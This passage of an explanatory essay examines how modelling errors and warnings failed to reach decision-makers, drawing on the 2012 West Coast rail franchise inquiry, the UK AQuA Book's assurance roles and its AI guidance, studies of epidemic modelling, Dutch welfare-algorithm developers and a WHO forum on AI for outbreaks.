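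The Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012), by Sam Laidlaw, a non-executive member of the department's board, describes two main errors. One was that officials misread the model's results, which were in 2010 prices, as the actual sums that owners would have to provide years later, after inflation. This made the necessary loans look nearly 50% smaller than they were.

The other error concerned how strongly railway revenue depends on the economy. The model assumed that revenue falls by about 1.4% when national income falls by 1%, whereas the department had told bidders that it would use 1.8% when it adjusted their forecasts. If the model had also used 1.8%, some loans would have had to be two or three times as large as those the department requested. With the loans it requested, a company might have failed in about 30% of the 500 scenarios. The inquiry found no record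 that anyone had audited the model.

An internal department paper, probably from January 2012, had warned that if revenue depended more strongly on the economy, the loans would probably have to be larger than bidders could provide. The project team also knew early on that bidders could not reliably predict their loans without the model. In March senior officials decided not to share the model, although they knew this made a legal challenge more likely. They gave bidders written guidance on the method and a table of illustrative figures instead.

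A committee set the final loans on 27 June. After the adjustments to the bids recommended by the department's consultants, the model put Virgin's loan at zero, but the committee asked Virgin for £40 million. It asked First West Coast for £140 million on top of what the company had already offered, which was less than the department's method would have required. None of the 14 officials at the meeting mentioned the written guidance, which committed the department to using the model. They relied instead on an earlier flow chart that seemed to leave room for judgement. All 14 were later interviewed by the inquiry team and gave conflicting accounts of how they had reached the figures. The minutes didn't help much, because officials had replaced a short draft with an even shorter final version.

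One person, a partner at the department's outside law firm, remembered the guidance and raised the problem with the project leader and the department's own lawyers within days, but nobody appears to have formally reported it to senior officials. The account of the loans then became less accurate as it moved up the hierarchy. A July paper stated that First West Coast's loan reflected "the view taken by the Department" after the adjustments. The version for a more senior committee omitted those words, so the loan seemed to follow directly from the calculation. The minister who approved the award received similarly inaccurate statements.

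A rule meant to keep the competition fair also made it harder for ministers to consider Virgin's complaints. Officials used code names for the bidders so that decision-makers would not know whose bid they were judging. When Virgin wrote to the Secretary of State to complain, she passed the decision to another minister to protect this anonymity, and the project leader advised against showing that minister the letter. The minister later read a critical report from Virgin, but an official had already reviewed it and found no significant new problem.

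Laidlaw found no evidence that ministers or the department's top executives knew about the flaws before they announced the winner. But the inquiry could not compel anyone to hand over documents and did not do a full email search. Laidlaw had also attended the meeting that approved the invitation to bid. The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) likewise concluded that none of the department's lines of defence had worked effectively, but the auditors had access to the same evidence, so this is only partly independent confirmation.

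### Who signs off a model now

In October 2012 the heads of the civil service asked Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, to examine how departments check the models behind their policies. His *Review of quality assurance*, published in March 2013, recommended that departments check the inputs, methods and outputs of every "business critical" model, according to *Lessons for the private sector*, a presentation by the accountancy body ICAEW. The Government Actuary's Department's *The Macpherson Review Progress After 5 Years* describes a burst of activity afterwards, in which some departments published lists of their most important models.

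In 2015 the UK government issued the AQuA Book, a guide to analytical quality assurance. The current edition, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), divides the work among four roles and makes one person accountable for each.

| Role | Main task | What this person signs off or confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | Explains the question, the deadline and the decision | The specification and the design; that the finished work meets the need |
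| Analyst | Builds and tests the model, and records its assumptions | The limits on using the results |
| Assurer | Checks the analyst's work | That the analyst properly planned, tested and documented it |
| Approver | Examines the work of both the analyst and the assurer | That the checks were sufficient |

One person may fill several roles in a small project, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people.

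Several of the rules address what went wrong in 2012. When departments reuse a model, they should consider whether the method still suits its purpose. An independent assurer might have noticed that the results were in 2010 prices. The book also recommends a log of who made each decision, why, and who signed it off, which could have settled the disagreement among the 14 officials.

The four roles would have done less about the committee itself. Its members chose their own figures rather than simply misreading the model, and their colleagues then told the minister that these figures had come from the calculation. The book recommends checks on how analysts present their results, but it does not make anyone responsible for checking what a committee later tells a minister about its own decision.

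The book also places firmer duties on modellers than on decision-makers. It marks compulsory duties with "shall" and advisory ones with "should", which officials must either follow or explain why they have not. The analyst "shall" describe the limits on using the results, but the commissioner only "should" understand and apply them. The commissioner also "should", "if possible", tell the analyst how different degrees of uncertainty would affect the decision. The forecasters needed this information from the health minister about missing and idle beds.

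The 2025 edition adds guidance on AI, which it mostly treats as a "black box" whose workings people cannot see or easily explain. The roles stay the same, but more depends on the design and on whether subject experts find the outputs plausible. The commissioner and analyst should first discuss whether such a model suits the problem. The analyst should plan to test it on data not used to build it, and consider automatic checks for unexpected behaviour. After delivery, the commissioner may receive regular reports on the model's "health", because a model trained on old data can become less accurate as conditions change.

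The approver has to confirm that the team has addressed all the risks and ethical concerns that a black box raises, which is hard for someone who cannot follow how the model reaches its results. In practice the approver will depend heavily on the assurer and the outside experts. The book leaves each department to judge how much testing is enough.

Departments were slow to open their models to outsiders. The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) counted 962 business-critical models on departments' central registers, nine years after Macpherson's review. Only nine of the 17 departments surveyed had published a register, and departments used six different definitions of "business-critical". The auditors found no public information on 45 of the 75 models they sampled, so outsiders couldn't tell whether departments had checked those models carefully. The 2025 edition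 asks departments to publish a list at least once a year, with exceptions for reasons such as national security and commercial interests.

Some errors still get through, as when the Department for Education's checks missed a mistake in its calculation of school funding for 2024–25. The department then ran an internal review and published an independent one, which praised the team for taking responsibility. The energy department trains staff to find mistakes in a deliberately sabotaged model, and a small team at the tax authority reviews a sample of important models from across the organisation. The Government Analysis Function presents these as examples of good practice, so they may not be typical.

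### Epidemic models and the officials who used them

Nobody has measured well whether models improve decisions during an epidemic. Rao, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), in *The utility of infectious disease modelling in informing decisions for outbreak response*, looked for studies that had assessed this. They screened almost 4,000 articles published since January 2019, added some that experts suggested, and included 33, most about COVID-19 and from high-income countries. None measured usefulness objectively. In 31, modellers reflected on their own work, and only two presented the views of decision-makers.

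The most common complaint was about data. Case reports arrived late or were inconsistent, and modellers often lacked the detail to answer questions about particular groups. National forecasts were also of limited use to local officials, who doubted that the forecasts applied to their area.

Uncertainty about the new coronavirus also caused trouble, because teams that made different assumptions gave officials conflicting results. In the Eastern Mediterranean region, this led to confusion and mistrust, and officials lost interest in the models. Decision-makers in North Carolina also found conflicting results confusing, but they still wanted to compare different teams' results. They felt more confident when the models agreed, and took disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. They also had colleagues who could interpret the results for them, which may have made the disagreement easier to use.

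Regular contact seems to have helped. In Nigeria, modellers and the government's task force held regular evening calls, so officials could get quick answers to new questions. New Zealand's policymakers could ask for particular simulations in sessions called "scenario sandpits". In the United States, later work on COVID-19 built on a network that already forecast influenza. Only one project, in Canada, reported working with people the decisions would affect, in this case an Indigenous community.

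But these accounts come mainly from people with a stake in whether the exchange worked. A modeller who spent months on evening calls with a ministry has a motive to believe they were worthwhile, and a team whose advice the ministry ignored may never write about it. Rao and colleagues warn that authors may also leave out political tensions and personal conflicts.

Interviews can reveal more of this. Oliwa and colleagues based their framework for poorer countries on a survey, interviews and workshops. They identified scepticism, political pressure and demands for quick results as barriers, and found that officials made better use of models they had helped to develop. According to Rao and colleagues, a related study led by Owek, who co-wrote the framework, also found rivalry among modellers and a dislike of research among officials. Neither barrier came up in the 33 articles.

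Some demands for speed are reasonable, because an outbreak keeps spreading while a model is being perfected. But people may drop the checks first to save time. On the West Coast franchise, outside and internal reviewers had identified serious risks, but finishing on time took priority.

Oliwa and colleagues want countries to train and pay local modellers before the next emergency. During the pandemic, many poorer countries depended on foreign modellers, who may not have understood local conditions, while some local researchers worked without a salary. Modellers who already know the ministry and its data need less time to understand what a minister is asking. They may also find it harder to tell her she is wrong, particularly if the ministry pays them.

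### Developers who became advisers

People who build algorithms for public services can make policy without meaning to. Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions*, interviewed 11 developers, managers and advisers who had worked on algorithms for the Dutch public sector. Ten had worked in social security, where such systems help allocate benefits or look for fraud, and one in education.

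Developers made many choices that looked technical but affected who would get help or come under suspicion. For example, they had to balance false accusations of fraud against undetected fraud. Somebody who knows the claimants' circumstances should have a say in that, but managers often left it to the technical staff. One manager, who relied on colleagues to advise when a model was good enough, called the decision "a bit of a grey area". Developers ended up giving advice that they might not have the knowledge to give.

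They also had trouble finding out what officials wanted. One developer found it "hard to get a focused answer" about how a municipality would use a model. That developer's team did not monitor what municipalities did with the results. Across the interviews, Dankloff and colleagues counted 90 references to evaluating systems but only 10 to monitoring them in use.

The interviewees thought that officials often could not interpret a system's limits and uncertainty. One adviser was not sure that inspectors understood why the software had flagged particular cases. The adviser added that a person the system was supposedly right to flag might have committed fraud or just filled in a form wrongly. If the records used to test the system count both as fraud, a high accuracy figure will not show how many of the people flagged had only made a mistake.

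None of the 11 was interviewed as a user of these systems, so the claim that officials lack the skills is second-hand. One manager said that municipalities might lack time as well as competence. An official with an hour to read about a model may understand it better than a trained statistician with two minutes.

Citizens were largely absent from the exchange. The researchers counted 189 references to developers and 22 to the people whom the systems affected. These counts are crude, because a complaint that citizens were missing also counts as a reference to them. But several interviewees confirmed the pattern, and one said that citizens did not participate directly. Earlier consultations had also gone badly, and a manager described the difficulty of getting a citizens' council out of "anger mode". After the childcare benefits scandal, though, developers could learn something from that anger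 about how much harm a false accusation does.

### AI models for outbreaks

In September 2026, *Leveraging AI for infectious disease modelling and public health decision making* (Kraemer, Tornimbene and colleagues) reported on a World Health Organization forum where researchers from universities and Google discussed AI in epidemic modelling. One attendee said that officials often find an AI system harder to follow than a model built on established epidemiology. This single remark does not show that officials in general trust familiar models more. A model that is easy to explain can also be wrong, and officials can misunderstand it, as they did on the West Coast franchise.

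Speakers suggested combining familiar models with AI so that health officials could feel more confident without losing control of their decisions. Participants also asked for clear documentation, meaningful estimates of uncertainty, and screens that let users explore the outputs. Because models from rich countries often work badly elsewhere, some proposed shared collections of test cases. Others argued that a simple model that runs offline may be more useful than a better one that a local health office cannot operate.

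Control was a particular concern for poorer countries. Health agencies there often depend on outside partners to interpret genetic data about viruses, and can lose control of the analysis in an emergency. Several groups are developing a tool in which a language model guides local staff through the analysis while they keep their own data. This would reduce their dependence on outside partners, but staff would still need a way to notice when the model's guidance is wrong.

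The forum also heard about tools that governments had used. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers worked with Virginia's health department on interactive displays of people's movements and vaccinations, meant to guide decisions about reopening and where to put vaccination sites. Members of the team also used internet searches to estimate local vaccine uptake one to two weeks ahead of official reports, which could help officials direct vaccines to places that need them. But Kraemer and colleagues describe the tools mainly from the researchers' side, and do not report which limits officials knew about or whether the tools improved any decision.

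The participants proposed surveying health organisations to find out where AI would be most useful. Modellers would then learn what officials need before they start building, which the Dutch developers had struggled to do.

### What failed to get through

Modellers most often lacked information about how decision-makers would use a result and what happened afterwards. Dutch developers could not find out how municipalities would use their models. The committee that set the railway loans left no clear record of its reasons. Epidemic modellers usually knew which decisions they were supposed to inform but seldom learned in any systematic way whether their advice had helped.

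More often, warnings about limits and uncertainty existed but did not reach the right person, or reached someone who could not use them. The transport department had an internal paper warning that bidders might be unable to provide large enough loans if revenue depended more strongly on the economy. Epidemic modellers published uncertain projections that journalists and officials sometimes took for firm predictions. More documentation would not have solved either problem unless somebody had the time to read it and the authority to respond.

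Standing arrangements between people look more promising than documents alone. The guidance for the railway bids made no difference at the committee meeting because nobody there brought it up, and the lawyer who remembered it had no effective way to stop the award. In North Carolina, decision-makers had colleagues who could interpret a model for them. The AQuA Book is meant to combine the two by giving named people documents to sign, but the 2022 figures measure only how much departments published, so they don't show whether warnings reached ministers. A department could test this by planting an error in a model, as the energy department does in training, and checking whether the approver hears about it before signing.
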